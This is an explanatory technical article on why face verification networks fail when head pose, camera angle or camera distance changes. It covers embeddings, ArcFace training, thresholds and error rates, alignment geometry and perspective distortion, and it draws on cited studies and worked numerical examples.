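# Why face recognition fails when viewpoint and perspective change, and how augmentation sweeps locate the failures

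## How a face verification system reaches its answer

Face verification means deciding whether two face images show the same person. A phone does this when it compares the face in front of its camera with the one its owner registered, and an airport gate does it when it compares a traveller with a passport photograph. In identification, a system instead searches a gallery of known people for the face in one image. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, trace the field back to 1960s experiments in which people marked facial features by hand, and to Takeo Kanade's fully automatic system of 1973. Deep neural networks have dominated the field since the 2010s.

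Face verification networks are very accurate on clear frontal photographs, but their answer for the same person can change when the head turns, the camera comes nearer, or something blurs or covers part of the image. To find where the answer changes, testers use an augmentation sweep, which alters an image in measured steps and records the system's answer at each one. Interpreting the results requires knowing how the system gets from two photographs to a yes or a no.

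### From photograph to embedding

The system first processes each photograph separately. A face detector outputs a rectangle around any face it finds. A landmark locator, often part of the same network, then estimates the pixel positions of a few facial points, commonly the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth.

Alignment software shifts, scales and rotates the image until those landmarks fall as near as possible to fixed positions in the crop. For three of the networks it compared, *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues, 2022) used crops of 112 by 112 pixels with both eyes on pixel row 52, at columns 38 and 74. For faces in profile, where only one eye is visible, it used the positions of that eye and the mouth instead. Alignment can adjust only two shifts, a scale and an angle, so it can level a tilted head but cannot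 turn a sideways one to the front.

The aligned crop goes into the embedding model, a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers called the embedding. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used 512 numbers, as did the network in *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark. A colour crop of that size holds 37,632 values, so the network compresses it heavily. No single number stands for the length of the nose or the colour of the eyes. Kim and colleagues point out that the network blends all visible cues, including expression and age, into one vector that is hard to interpret. The embedding's format does not separate identity from head position.

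With an embedding for each photograph, the system can compute a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\|e_1\|\,\|e_2\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator is the product of their vector lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

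Training decides where the embeddings fall. The main training set of Deng and colleagues held 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, and the network's exercise was to name the person in each image. It keeps one reference direction, or centre, for every person. Ordinary training is content once an image lies closer in angle to its own person's centre than to anyone else's. ArcFace makes the exercise harder by adding a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between an image and its own centre before the comparison. Take an image 40 degrees from its own centre and 65 degrees from the nearest other one. Without the margin it counts as correct with room to spare. With the margin the 40 degrees become 69, which is more than 65, so training goes on pulling the image towards its own centre and pushing it away from the others. For one image of person $y$ the quantity that training reduces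 is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle to the centre of person $j$, $m$ is the margin, and $s$, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, sharpens the contrast between near and far centres. Two related methods put the penalty elsewhere: SphereFace multiplies the angle and CosFace subtracts from the cosine.

On a smaller training set, Deng and colleagues found that the mean angle between an image's embedding and the centre of its own person's embeddings was 38.45 degrees with the margin, against 50.50 degrees for a comparable network without it. The mean angle from one person's centre to the nearest other person's grew from 59.23 to 65.83 degrees with the margin. After training, they discarded the reference directions and kept only the embedding network, which can process faces of people who were not in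 the training set.

### From score to answer

A genuine pair consists of two images of one person, an impostor pair of two images of different people. The word "impostor" implies no deceit, since test organisers mostly just pair strangers' photographs. The system answers "same person" when a pair's similarity score is at or above a threshold $T$, and it can therefore err in two ways. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that it accepts. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), part of a long-running evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses definitions equivalent to these, for $N$ genuine scores $u_i$ and $M$ impostor scores $v_i$:

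$$\mathrm{FNMR}(T)=\frac{\#\{u_i<T\}}{N},\qquad \mathrm{FMR}(T)=\frac{\#\{v_i\ge T\}}{M}$$

The cosine formula doesn't determine the threshold, so operators usually choose one that meets a tolerable FMR. With 10,000 impostor pairs and a target of 0.1%, the operator sorts the impostor scores from highest to lowest and takes the tenth as the threshold, so that ten pairs score at or above it (assuming no ties). *AIFR* (2026), a paper on recognising people through make-up and anime-style portraits, gives the general rule that the threshold for a target rate $r$ is the $(1-r)$ quantile of the impostor scores.

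A threshold applies only to the model it was chosen for. The *AIFR* experiments recompute it after retraining a model, because retraining changes the embeddings. In NIST's test, some algorithms produce raw scores between 0 and 1, while others produce scores in the thousands. Even when two models both use the cosine, a score of 0.30 can mean different things. It is also good practice to choose the threshold on one set of images and measure errors on another, as de Freitas Pereira and colleagues did with a target FMR of 0.1%.

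The number of impostor pairs in a test limits how low a false match rate it can support. By the statistical "rule of three", a system that makes no false match in $M$ independent comparisons may still have a true rate of up to about $3/M$, at 95% confidence. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), probably the best-known test set, has 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs in its standard form, as *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) describes it, so it can hardly be used to measure rates below 0.1%. NIST notes that the practical limit is somewhat above $3/M$, because tests reuse images and the comparisons are then not independent. NIST's own test on visa photographs had around ten billion impostor comparisons.

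How strict the target should be depends on the use. NIST suggests that a good threshold for unlocking a phone might admit a random stranger once in 10,000 attempts and refuse the owner once in 100,000. The default in NIST's continuing one-to-one test is far stricter, at one false match in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At that setting, an algorithm from the company Iris ID rejected 1.08% of pairs of border photographs that showed the same person in March 2026.

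### One person, two answers

Three angles describe a head's orientation relative to the camera. Yaw is a turn to the left or right, as in shaking the head. Pitch is a tilt up or down, as in nodding. Roll is rotation within the image plane, as when an ear moves towards a shoulder. Alignment removes most roll, but yaw and pitch change which parts of the face the camera can see.

All three occur in ordinary use. Attendants took NIST's border-crossing photographs of cooperative travellers, but under time pressure, and the heads vary in yaw, pitch and roll. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, from the successor to the same evaluation, gives an example of pitch. If nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall or very short person, it photographs the face from below or above, and false non-matches become more likely.

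An example with invented numbers shows how this alters an answer. A system has a threshold of 0.30. A woman's passport portrait and a frontal snapshot of her score 0.62, and the system answers "same person". She then turns her head 60 degrees to one side, and nothing else about the scene changes. The portrait and the new snapshot score 0.27, so the system now answers "different people", although her identity is the same. This is a decision flip, a change of the answer for a pair when only the applied change differs. Converted back into angles, the first two embeddings lie 52 degrees apart and the second two 74, with the threshold at 73. (These are angles between lists of 512 numbers, and they have no fixed relation to the 60 degrees of yaw.)

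The operator could lower the threshold to 0.25. The turned pair would then pass, and so would every impostor pair with a score from 0.25 up to 0.30. Suppose that of 10,000 impostor pairs, 10 score at least 0.30 and 40 score at least 0.25:

| Threshold (illustrative) | Frontal pair, score 0.62 | Turned pair, score 0.27 | False matches in 10,000 impostor pairs | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | same person | different people | 10 | 0.1% |
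| 0.25 | same person | same person | 40 | 0.4% |

False matches have quadrupled. The lower threshold applies to everyone, including people who face the camera squarely and didn't need it.

Deng and colleagues found that differences in pose and age widen the angles within genuine pairs, which also shifts the best threshold. In *UFPR-PEs*, genuine and impostor scores separate almost perfectly on good frontal photographs. On a hard subset with profile poses, severe occlusion and low resolution, the genuine scores drop sharply and the two groups overlap heavily, so no threshold gets every pair right.

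### Where the system can fail

The embedding caused the low score in the example, but a system can also reject a genuine pair for two reasons that arise earlier in the process.

If the detector finds no face, there is no embedding to compare. NIST counted how often each algorithm failed to produce a template, the stored form of a face, and gives a missed face as the typical cause. One algorithm from the Chinese University of Hong Kong failed on 0.04% of visa photographs and 12.78% of "wild" photographs, a set with many photojournalism-style pictures and wide variation in yaw and pitch. NIST assigns a low score to any comparison with a failed template, which raises the FNMR. It also lowers the FMR, because an impostor pair without a template cannot match.

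*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial services on degraded versions of LFW and separately reported the samples in which no face was found. Under Gaussian noise, a random grain over the whole image, Aliyun's service rejected 89.96% of the samples and was right on 99.17% of those it accepted. With rejections counted as errors, its accuracy was 9.95%. Someone who saw only the higher accuracy would call the service robust, while the lower one alone might lead them to retrain the embedding model, even though most samples were rejected before reaching it.

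Misplaced landmarks are harder to notice, because the system still returns a score. In the face crops used by de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, the eyes are 36 pixels apart. If the locator places one eye four pixels too low, an alignment based only on the eyes will rotate the face by about six degrees. Fitting to five landmarks reduces the error but does not remove it. The researchers wanted to compare only the recognition models, so they aligned every image using hand-marked landmarks. Their error rates therefore exclude the effects of missed faces and misplaced landmarks, and a working system could do worse.

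Finally, detection and alignment may both succeed while the embedding moves too far, as in the example above. A tester can tell the cases apart by logging the detector's output, drawing the landmarks on the image, and repeating the comparison with landmarks marked by hand. If the score stays low, the embedding is the cause. It also matters whether the tester alters the image before or after alignment. Kang and colleagues degraded the photographs after aligning them, so the losses they measured for 19 open-source models came from the embedding alone.

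Near-perfect accuracy on easy photographs does not show which changes a model tolerates. The ArcFace model that reached 99.82% on LFW reached only 92.08% on CPLFW, a variant with larger differences in pose. The ranking of models can also reverse. In tests by Kang and colleagues, the newer TopoFR model beat an ArcFace model by 99.78% to 99.50% on clean LFW images, but averaged 92.49% against 95.16% across 20 kinds of corruption. Harder photographs alone do not solve the problem, because many modern test sets mix pose, occlusion, lighting and image quality, and de Freitas Pereira and colleagues observe that an error on such a set does not reveal its cause.

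## Why a turned head changes the answer

Turning the head can make two images of the same person less similar to a face recognition network for four reasons. The head hides part of the face, alignment cannot put the visible part back in its usual place, the network probably had few such views in training, and the embedding encodes the head's angle as well as the person's identity. The first two reasons follow from geometry, and several groups have measured pose in embeddings directly. Some experiments support the role of training data, but much of what researchers write about it is inference.

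### The hidden side and the new side

An upright cylinder is a crude but useful model of a head. A distant camera sees half of its circumference, or 180 degrees. If the cylinder turns by 60 degrees, the camera still sees 180 degrees, but only 120 of them were visible before. The other 60 are new surface, which on a real head is the area around the ear, and they fill a quarter of the cylinder's width in the picture. After a 90-degree turn, the two views share half of the visible surface, and the part that faces the camera in one view is edge-on in the other. Two views of a real face share even less, because the nose sticks out and covers part of the far eye and cheek well before 90 degrees.

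A turned head hides the far side of the face, but the two halves are roughly alike, so the hidden side is easier to replace than missing depth. A frontal photograph shows how wide a nose is but gives only faint cues, mostly shading, to how far it projects, and that projection is most of what a profile photograph shows.

*Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance* (Banerjee, Scheirer and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a change of head shape matters at different angles. The researchers took sets of 1,000 synthetic faces, wrapped each face's skin texture around three different 3D head models, and rendered the results at yaws of 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. A face recognition network then compared renderings with the same texture on different heads. The match rate fell rapidly as the yaw grew, even though the researchers had chosen the heads that best fitted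 each texture. It fell less with a second rendering method that evens out the jawline, as one would expect if shape was the cause. The size of the effect may not carry over from computer renderings to photographs, but its direction suggests that heads that look alike from the front can look different from the side. A network with only a frontal photograph can therefore at best estimate what profile usually goes with such a face.

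### What alignment cannot undo

Alignment software usually applies a similarity transform, which moves each point $(x,y)$ of the photograph to a new position:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\y'\end{pmatrix}=s\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\\sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}t_x\\t_y\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $s$ is the scale, $\varphi$ is the angle, and $t_x$ and $t_y$ are the two shifts. Every distance in the picture changes by the same factor $s$, so the ratio of the distance between the eyes to the distance from eyes to mouth stays the same. Alignment can undo roll because roll preserves this ratio, but yaw changes it.

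Take a point on the head that lies $X$ to the side of the midline and $Z$ forward of the eyes. Under a distant camera, a yaw of $\theta$ leaves its height in the picture unchanged and puts it at the horizontal position

$$x=X\cos\theta+Z\sin\theta$$

The eyes lie at about the same depth, so the second term cancels when one subtracts their positions, and the distance between them shrinks with $\cos\theta$. It falls to 0.71 of its frontal value at 45 degrees and to 0.50 at 60. (A nearby camera adds a distortion of its own, which the next section covers.)

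Suppose that a frontal crop is 112 by 112 pixels, with the eyes on row 52 and 36 pixels apart, and the corners of the mouth 40 pixels below them. At 60 degrees of yaw, the eyes appear half as far apart, so software that aligns only the eyes has to double the size of the face to get them 36 pixels apart again. This puts the mouth 80 pixels below the eyes, on row 132, which is outside the crop.

Fitting all five landmarks by least squares avoids this, but it is a compromise in which none of the points fits well. For the same invented face the fit works out as follows:

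| Yaw | Distance between the eyes, relative to frontal | Enlargement, eyes only | Enlargement, five points | Eyes apart after five-point fit (target 36 pixels) | Nose tip off target after five-point fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 36 pixels | 0 pixels |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 32 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 45° | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 27 pixels | 11 pixels |
| 60° | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.04 | 19 pixels | 13 pixels |

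The face keeps roughly its proper size, but at 60 degrees one eye sits only 6 pixels from the middle of the crop, where frontal crops show the bridge of the nose. An affine transform, which has two more adjustable numbers, could stretch the picture sideways until the eyes are 36 pixels apart again, but this would move the tip of the nose 31 pixels to one side of the midline. Slanting the picture as well could bring the nose back, but it would push the mouth 62 pixels to the other side (in this example, the mouth is at the same depth as the eyes). No flat transform of the picture can put the eyes, nose and mouth all in their correct positions, because the tip of the nose is farther forward than the rest.

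All this assumes that the landmarks are right. Mesec and Jović (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization*, found landmark detection inaccurate and inconsistent on extreme profiles, and report that the usual five-point alignment often fails there. For their profile images they used three points instead (the top of the nose, one corner of the mouth and a point near the ear) and took the target heights from an aligned frontal photograph of the same person. That works for preparing training data, but not for verification, where it isn't yet known whether the two photographs show the same person. Plesh, Križaj and colleagues, in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, limited their pose experiments to 30 degrees either way because they found that standard landmark detection could not handle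 larger angles. Neither group reports the landmark error in pixels at each angle, so it is unclear how much of the trouble with profiles comes from misplaced landmarks and how much from correct landmarks that no similarity transform can fit.

Inaccurate landmarks can also spoil the correction of roll. According to the 2022 review *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images*, roll should matter least of the three angles because pre-processing can remove it. But in *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018), Lu, Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that roll greatly affected verification on photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. They attribute this to imperfect alignment of faces at extreme roll, and suggest that earlier studies missed the effect because they may have used manually aligned faces.

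### Rare views in training

Cao, Rong and colleagues (2018), in *Pose-Robust Face Recognition via Deep Residual Equivariant Mapping*, call the imbalance between frontal and profile training images a key reason for poor results on profiles. Mesec and Jović describe most public face datasets as mainly frontal. Both descriptions are plausible, since people mostly publish photographs in which they face the camera, but neither paper gives the number of training images at each angle. Measured pose distributions for the large training sets would be much better evidence. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition* (2016) reports that the VGG-Face network handled yaws up to 67.5 degrees but performed much worse at full profile, and it offers the shortage of profile training images only as a possible reason.

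With a loss like ArcFace's, the few profile images in a training set can influence training much more than their number suggests, because an image far from its own centre can have a much larger loss. This example uses the formula and settings from the previous section and counts only the nearest rival centre, 65 degrees away. A frontal image 25 degrees from its own centre has a loss of about 0.00002, while a profile image 70 degrees from its own centre has a loss of about 37. Rare views are often said to do badly because a view that makes up 2% of the images contributes only 2% of the terms in the training loss, but that explanation ignores how much the size of those terms varies.

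If a person has no profile photograph in the training set, no term in the loss ties that person's profile to their front view. The network can learn how to handle profiles only from the people who do have them. If there are few such people, it may fit their particular pictures without learning a rule that works for anyone else. This last claim is an inference from how the loss works, and a direct test would have to vary the number of people with profiles while holding everything else fixed.

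In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic faces, changing only one attribute at a time, such as head angle, age or lighting. For each attribute, they fine-tuned ArcFace and AdaFace models on 10,000 synthetic people. (AdaFace is a related method that adapts the margin to image quality.) On held-out images that varied in one attribute, the model fine-tuned on that attribute always had the lowest loss.

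They also devised a measure of invariance, which checks whether nearby embeddings of the same person move in the same direction when an attribute changes slightly. Aligned movements mean that the model responds to the attribute systematically, while disordered ones suggest that training has made the model largely invariant to it. Before fine-tuning, head angle and age were among the attributes to which FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace were least invariant. Fine-tuning on head angle raised invariance to head angle more than fine-tuning on anything else did. The measure ignores how far an embedding moves, so it does not show how much the similarity score changes.

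Mesec and Jović trained two otherwise identical networks on 5.8 million images, but for one network they randomly converted about a fifth of the images into synthetic profiles. On a laboratory test with 137 people, that network correctly identified 78.6% of 90-degree views, compared with 70.03% for the other. The result supports the training-data explanation, but the software that produced the profiles had learned from a private collection of paired frontal and profile images of about 50,000 people. The network trained with them therefore benefited from outside knowledge of how profiles look, as well as from a better balance of angles.

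### Pose inside the embedding

The finished embedding still contains information about pose, even though training pushes all images of a person towards one centre. Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*. They took the embeddings of 24,502 images of 500 people from two networks and fitted a linear predictor of yaw to 18,000 of them. A linear predictor only multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can find the yaw only if the embedding holds it in a fairly simple form. On the remaining images, its predictions were within 8.06 degrees of the true yaw for one network and 8.59 for the other.

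The researchers had split the collection by image, so the same people could appear in both the fitting and test sets. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, used 22,248 faces of 3,531 people and tested the predictor only on people left out of the fitting. Its yaw predictions, made from embeddings of 512 numbers, still came within 7.35 degrees. In both studies, however, another algorithm had estimated the "true" yaw. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, had avoided that problem by using laser scans of 140 heads, rendered at five known yaws from 0 to 60 degrees under two kinds of lighting. The mean error in that study was 6.34 degrees.

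Information about yaw is spread across the embedding. In the 2020 experiments, viewpoint explained on average 0.2% of the variation in each of the embedding's 512 numbers, compared with 69.1% for identity. Predicting yaw from 32 randomly chosen numbers worked no better than chance, and accurate prediction required nearly half of the 512. An operator therefore can't remove the pose by deleting a few numbers.

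A face recognition system can work well even when its embeddings encode pose. The network that Hill and colleagues studied distinguished the 140 heads almost perfectly across all the views. But the cosine uses every number in the embedding, so anything that varies with yaw affects the score. In their data, the scores of same-person pairs form separate peaks according to the difference in viewpoint and lighting.

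Plesh and colleagues later found the same thing in three other networks. They averaged the embeddings of faces at each of five yaws between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right, and in each network the averages lay along a similar horseshoe-shaped curve. They then shifted a frontal embedding by the difference between two averages and decoded the result into a picture. The decoded head turned with two of the networks but responded less with the ArcFace model, which may mean that this model tolerates pose better.

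Training does seem to reduce pose information without removing it. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, found that the final layer held less information about yaw than about age or sex, and that information about all three declined during training. But a better network doesn't necessarily hold less pose information. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) examined networks that recognise people by their bodies and found that the stronger ones seemed to retain more non-identity information. A linear model could read out viewpoint, among other things. This finding may not apply to faces.

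The effect of turning the head also differs between people. For 38 people with at least 20 frontal and 20 profile images each, the 2016 study checked which of the embedding's 320 numbers differed reliably between the two views. The share that differed was 55.31% for one person, but only 2.5% for George W. Bush and under 10% for the singer Bono, whose tinted glasses are easy to spot from any side. The network was markedly better at recognising the seven people whose embeddings changed least. A test on a handful of faces could easily make a model look better or worse than it is.

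### Strangers in the same pose

If pose enters the score, it should affect impostor pairs too. A simplified model shows how. Suppose that 90% of the score comes from an identity part of the embedding and 10% from a pose part:

$$\text{score}=0.9\,c_{\text{identity}}+0.1\,c_{\text{pose}}$$

Here each $c$ is the cosine between the corresponding parts of the two embeddings. Let $c_{\text{pose}}$ be 1 when the two heads share a pose and 0 when their poses are very different. Suppose a difficult genuine pair has an identity cosine of 0.30, and two strangers who look alike have an identity cosine of 0.25. In very different poses, the pairs score 0.27 and 0.225, and a system with a threshold of 0.30 rejects both. In the same pose, they score 0.37 and 0.325, and the system accepts both. In this model, differences in pose raise the FNMR, and shared poses raise the FMR.

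Real embeddings are not so neatly divided, and there is little direct evidence on how viewpoint affects similarity scores between strangers. Hill and colleagues looked for an effect and mostly did not find one. Viewpoint produced visible peaks in the scores of different-person pairs only after they morphed the faces at least halfway towards the average face. With realistic faces, identity dominated. However, they tested views only up to 60 degrees, and looking for visible peaks is a coarse test. It can miss a small shift in the scores, which can matter a lot at the extreme upper end of the distribution, where false matches occur.

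Cao and colleagues report that a network with 99.3% accuracy on LFW tended to falsely match profiles of different people. A shared pose component in the embeddings would explain this, but so would a lack of information. In 2016, Parde and colleagues mapped all their embeddings in two dimensions and found that the images at the centre were all of poor quality, including extreme views and covered faces. If a network places images it can't encode well in one region, profiles of different people will end up close together there for reasons that have little to do with the exact angle.

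An older experiment isolated pose more cleanly. In *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?*, Dutta, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers (2013) compared a synthetic average face, always frontal, with photographs of the same 250 people taken from different camera positions. Only the pose of the photographs changed, and the distribution of impostor scores changed with it in all four systems tested. In one commercial system, the mean score appeared to rise steadily as the photographs approached the frontal view. This could be because their pose was closer to that of the average face or because frontal photographs are the clearest, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The systems also predate the networks now in use.

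A proper measurement would use a fixed threshold and report the false match rate (FMR) separately for pairs of frontal faces, pairs of profiles turned the same way, and pairs with one of each. Until operators have these figures for their own model, it is safer not to assume that an FMR measured on randomly paired photographs holds at a gate where everybody looks towards the same screen.

### Cameras above and below the face

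Pitch has the same geometry in the vertical direction. Vertical distances shrink with the cosine of the angle, and the parts of the face that stick out shift up or down. A camera 3 metres above the floor and 2 metres from a person whose face is at 1.6 metres looks down on that face at 35 degrees. From 10 metres away, the angle is 8 degrees. A drone 30 metres up and 30 metres away sees a level face from about 43 degrees above.

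When the invented face described earlier is seen from 35 degrees above, the mouth moves from 40 pixels below the eyes to 33, before any rescaling, and the gap between the tip of the nose and the mouth shrinks from 20 pixels to 6. The distance between the eyes does not change. Both eyes also stay in view, so landmarks are easier to locate than in a profile. But pitch is harder than yaw to cover with augmented training images. A face seen from the left is roughly the mirror image of the same face seen from the right, so developers commonly mirror training images to get both views. Flipping a view from above vertically only produces an upside-down face.

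Studies of pose have largely neglected pitch. Cao and colleagues corrected only for yaw because they considered images with large pitch rare. Because most of their images were near level, Parde and colleagues (2016) predicted only whether pitch was within 8 degrees of level. They got 77.0% and 71.5% right with the two networks, but the imbalance in the images makes those figures less impressive than they look. Dhar, Castillo and Chellappa (2019), in *On measuring the iconicity of a face*, trained a small network to estimate from an embedding how well an image will match others of the same person. They report that the estimate falls as pitch, yaw or roll grows. This suggests that pitch has a real effect on matching, but it does not measure how many genuine pairs a system would reject.

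The usual test sets can't supply the number either. Mesec and Jović estimated the head angles in three of them. In CFP-FP, a set designed to compare frontal faces with profiles, the two images of a pair differ on average by 68.67 degrees of yaw and 12.40 degrees of pitch. In LFW, the average differences are 28.09 degrees of yaw and 12.21 degrees of pitch. Because the pitch differences are small, a model can do very well on both sets and still be largely untested for a camera mounted near the ceiling.

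## Why camera distance changes the shape of a face

The apparent proportions of a face change with camera distance, even when the person looks straight at the camera. In a selfie taken at arm's length, the nose looks large and the ears look small or are hidden, while a portrait taken from across the room shows a broader, flatter face. This effect is called perspective distortion.

Camera distance matters for verification because selfies are now compared with portraits in official use. Kabbani, Le Pessot and colleagues (2025) note in *Radial Distortion in Face Images* that many countries are introducing services that let people enrol with a selfie, which becomes the reference image for later checks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *DisCO* that selfies are usually taken from 20 to 60 cm away.

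### The pinhole camera

In the simplest model of a camera, light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through a tiny hole and lands on a flat sensor. The distance from the hole to the sensor is the focal length $f$. Take a feature of width $W$ at depth $Z$ in front of the hole. The rays from its two edges form a triangle on each side of the hole, and the two triangles have the same shape, so the width $w$ of the image satisfies $w/f=W/Z$, or

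$$w=\frac{fW}{Z}$$

The parts of a face lie at different depths. Suppose that the tip of the nose is 3 cm in front of the eyes and the ears are 10 cm behind them. If the eyes are $D$ centimetres from the camera, the magnification of the nose relative to the ears is

$$\frac{f/(D-3)}{f/(D+10)}=\frac{D+10}{D-3}$$

At 30 cm this is 40/27, or 1.48. At 150 cm it is 160/147, or 1.09.

Focal length doesn't change a face's proportions, because zooming in multiplies every width in the picture by the same factor. Cropping the picture and enlarging the crop does the same. Wide-angle lenses have a reputation for making noses look big because photographers who use them step closer to fill the frame. A telephoto lens used from the same spot would give the face the same proportions.

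Alignment cannot remove the distortion either, because it also scales the whole picture by the same factor. For the table, the eyes are also assumed to be 6.3 cm apart and the head 15 cm wide at the ears, and each picture is scaled so that the eyes are 36 pixels apart.

| Camera to eyes | Nose magnified relative to ears | Width at the ears after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1.76 | 57 pixels |
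| 30 cm | 1.48 | 64 pixels |
| 60 cm | 1.23 | 73 pixels |
| 100 cm | 1.13 | 78 pixels |
| 150 cm | 1.09 | 80 pixels |
| 400 cm | 1.03 | 84 pixels |

Most of the change happens close to the camera. Moving from 30 to 60 cm alters the ratio more than moving from 60 cm to 4 metres.

At short distances the ears may not be visible at all. Let the edge of the cheek be 6.5 cm from the midline and 2 cm behind the eyes. At 30 cm, the cheek's edge lands 35 pixels from the midline of the aligned crop and the ear 32 pixels, so the cheek covers the ear. At 150 cm, the cheek lands at 37 pixels and the ear at 40, and the ear is in view. No rearrangement of the pixels in the close photograph can recover the hidden ear. (For the same reason, a planar warp, which treats the photograph as a flat card, cannot reproduce a change of distance.)

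A short camera distance also makes a turned head harder to align. At 45 degrees of yaw, one eye is about 4.5 cm closer to the camera than the other. The nearer eye appears 16% larger at 30 cm, but only 3% larger at 150 cm.

### Distortion from the lens

Lenses can also cause radial distortion, or the fish-eye effect, which curves straight lines and depends on the optics. Perspective distortion occurs with any lens, according to *An End-to-End Depth-Based Pipeline for Selfie Image Rectification* (2024), which also notes that the literature uses the term "face distortion" ambiguously.

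The difference matters when reading test results. Kabbani and colleagues applied artificial radial distortion, from very mild to severe, to photographs from LFW and used ArcFace to compare the faces. Discarding more and more of the images that their distortion detectors rated worst hardly changed the false non-match rate (FNMR). They attribute this partly to aligning and cropping the face, which makes the distortion much less visible.

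This test is weak evidence about selfies. Its formulas move each pixel according to its distance from the centre of the image, regardless of depth, so they cannot enlarge a nose relative to an ear at the same distance from the centre, or hide an ear behind a cheek. The test also compared distorted images only with one another, so it does not show how much worse they did than undistorted ones.

### Early recognition tests

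Valente and Soatto believed their 2015 paper, *Perspective Distortion Modeling, Learning and Compensation*, was the first to systematically measure the effect of perspective distortion on face recognition. They photographed about 100 people in a studio at seven focal lengths from 10 to 70 mm, moving the camera from 12.7 to 88.6 cm away to keep the face the same size in the picture. For 67 of these people, they also took five photographs each, with different expressions, at the longest distance. These photographs formed the gallery that each algorithm used to identify the person in a new photograph.

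They tested three algorithms, all from before deep networks dominated the field. "Eigenfaces" compares faces along the main directions in which a set of face images varies. Sparse coding rebuilds the new photograph from as few gallery photographs as possible and names the person whose photographs fit best. One version used a shrunken image of the whole face, and the other used only the right eye and the mouth. The distances between the two extremes in this table follow from the focal lengths:

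| Focal length | Distance | Eigenfaces | Sparse coding, whole face | Sparse coding, eye and mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 13 cm | 52.24% | 82.09% | 41.79% |
| 17 mm | 22 cm | 77.61% | 91.04% | 76.12% |
| 22 mm | 28 cm | 79.10% | 94.03% | 77.61% |
| 24 mm | 30 cm | 91.04% | 98.51% | 82.09% |
| 34 mm | 43 cm | 86.57% | 100% | 89.55% |
| 50 mm | 63 cm | 88.06% | 98.51% | 89.55% |
| 70 mm | 89 cm | 86.57% | 100% | 85.07% |

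The largest losses occur at 13 cm, closer than almost anyone takes a selfie. At 22 cm, each algorithm correctly named six fewer people than at 89 cm, a loss of 9 percentage points. From 30 cm on, the counts mostly differ by no more than two or three people, in either direction. Valente and Soatto call the effect negligible when both photographs are taken from more than half a metre away, and less harmful than turned heads, occlusion or changes in lighting.

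Their test was also easier than verification. The algorithms always picked the most similar of 67 people, so a genuine pair's score could drop a lot without causing an error, as long as nobody else scored higher. A verification system with a fixed threshold might have rejected the same pair.

### One person at two distances

*What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* (Bas and Smith, 2017) uses ten scanned heads to calculate how far perspective moves 70 facial landmarks from where they would appear with an infinitely distant camera. The average shift drops below 1% of the distance between the eyes only at about 2.5 metres. At half a metre it is about 6%, according to the review *3D Morphable Face Models* (2019).

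They then used real photographs from the Caltech Multi-Distance Portraits, which show 53 people from seven distances, with 55 landmarks marked by hand on each face. Between 61 and 488 cm, the landmarks of the same person differed on average by 3.11% of the distance between the eyes. The landmarks of each person and the most similar other person at the same distance differed by less, 2.86% at 61 cm and 2.83% at 488 cm.

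The second comparison uses the best match among 52 other people, so it does not show that strangers usually have more similar landmarks than one person at two distances. The gap is also small compared with the error in marking landmarks. Bas and Smith cite an earlier study in which two people marking the same face typically differed by 3% of the distance between the eyes. But Bas and Smith expect the effect to grow in a larger collection, where close matches between strangers are more common.

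The result is a serious problem for any method that identifies people by measuring distances between facial features, as some forensic examiners have done. It is weaker evidence of a problem for face recognition networks, which also use skin texture, the eyebrows and details of the eyes. Texture changes much less than proportions when the camera moves back, so a network could in principle learn to give it more weight.

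### Tests on deep networks

To see whether access to the whole picture solves the problem, Bas and Smith tested a deep network that estimates a 3D face shape from one photograph. Its developers had trained it to give the same shape for different photographs of a person, but it failed to do so for the nearest and farthest photographs of the 53 people. For most people, the estimated shape most closely matched somebody else's.

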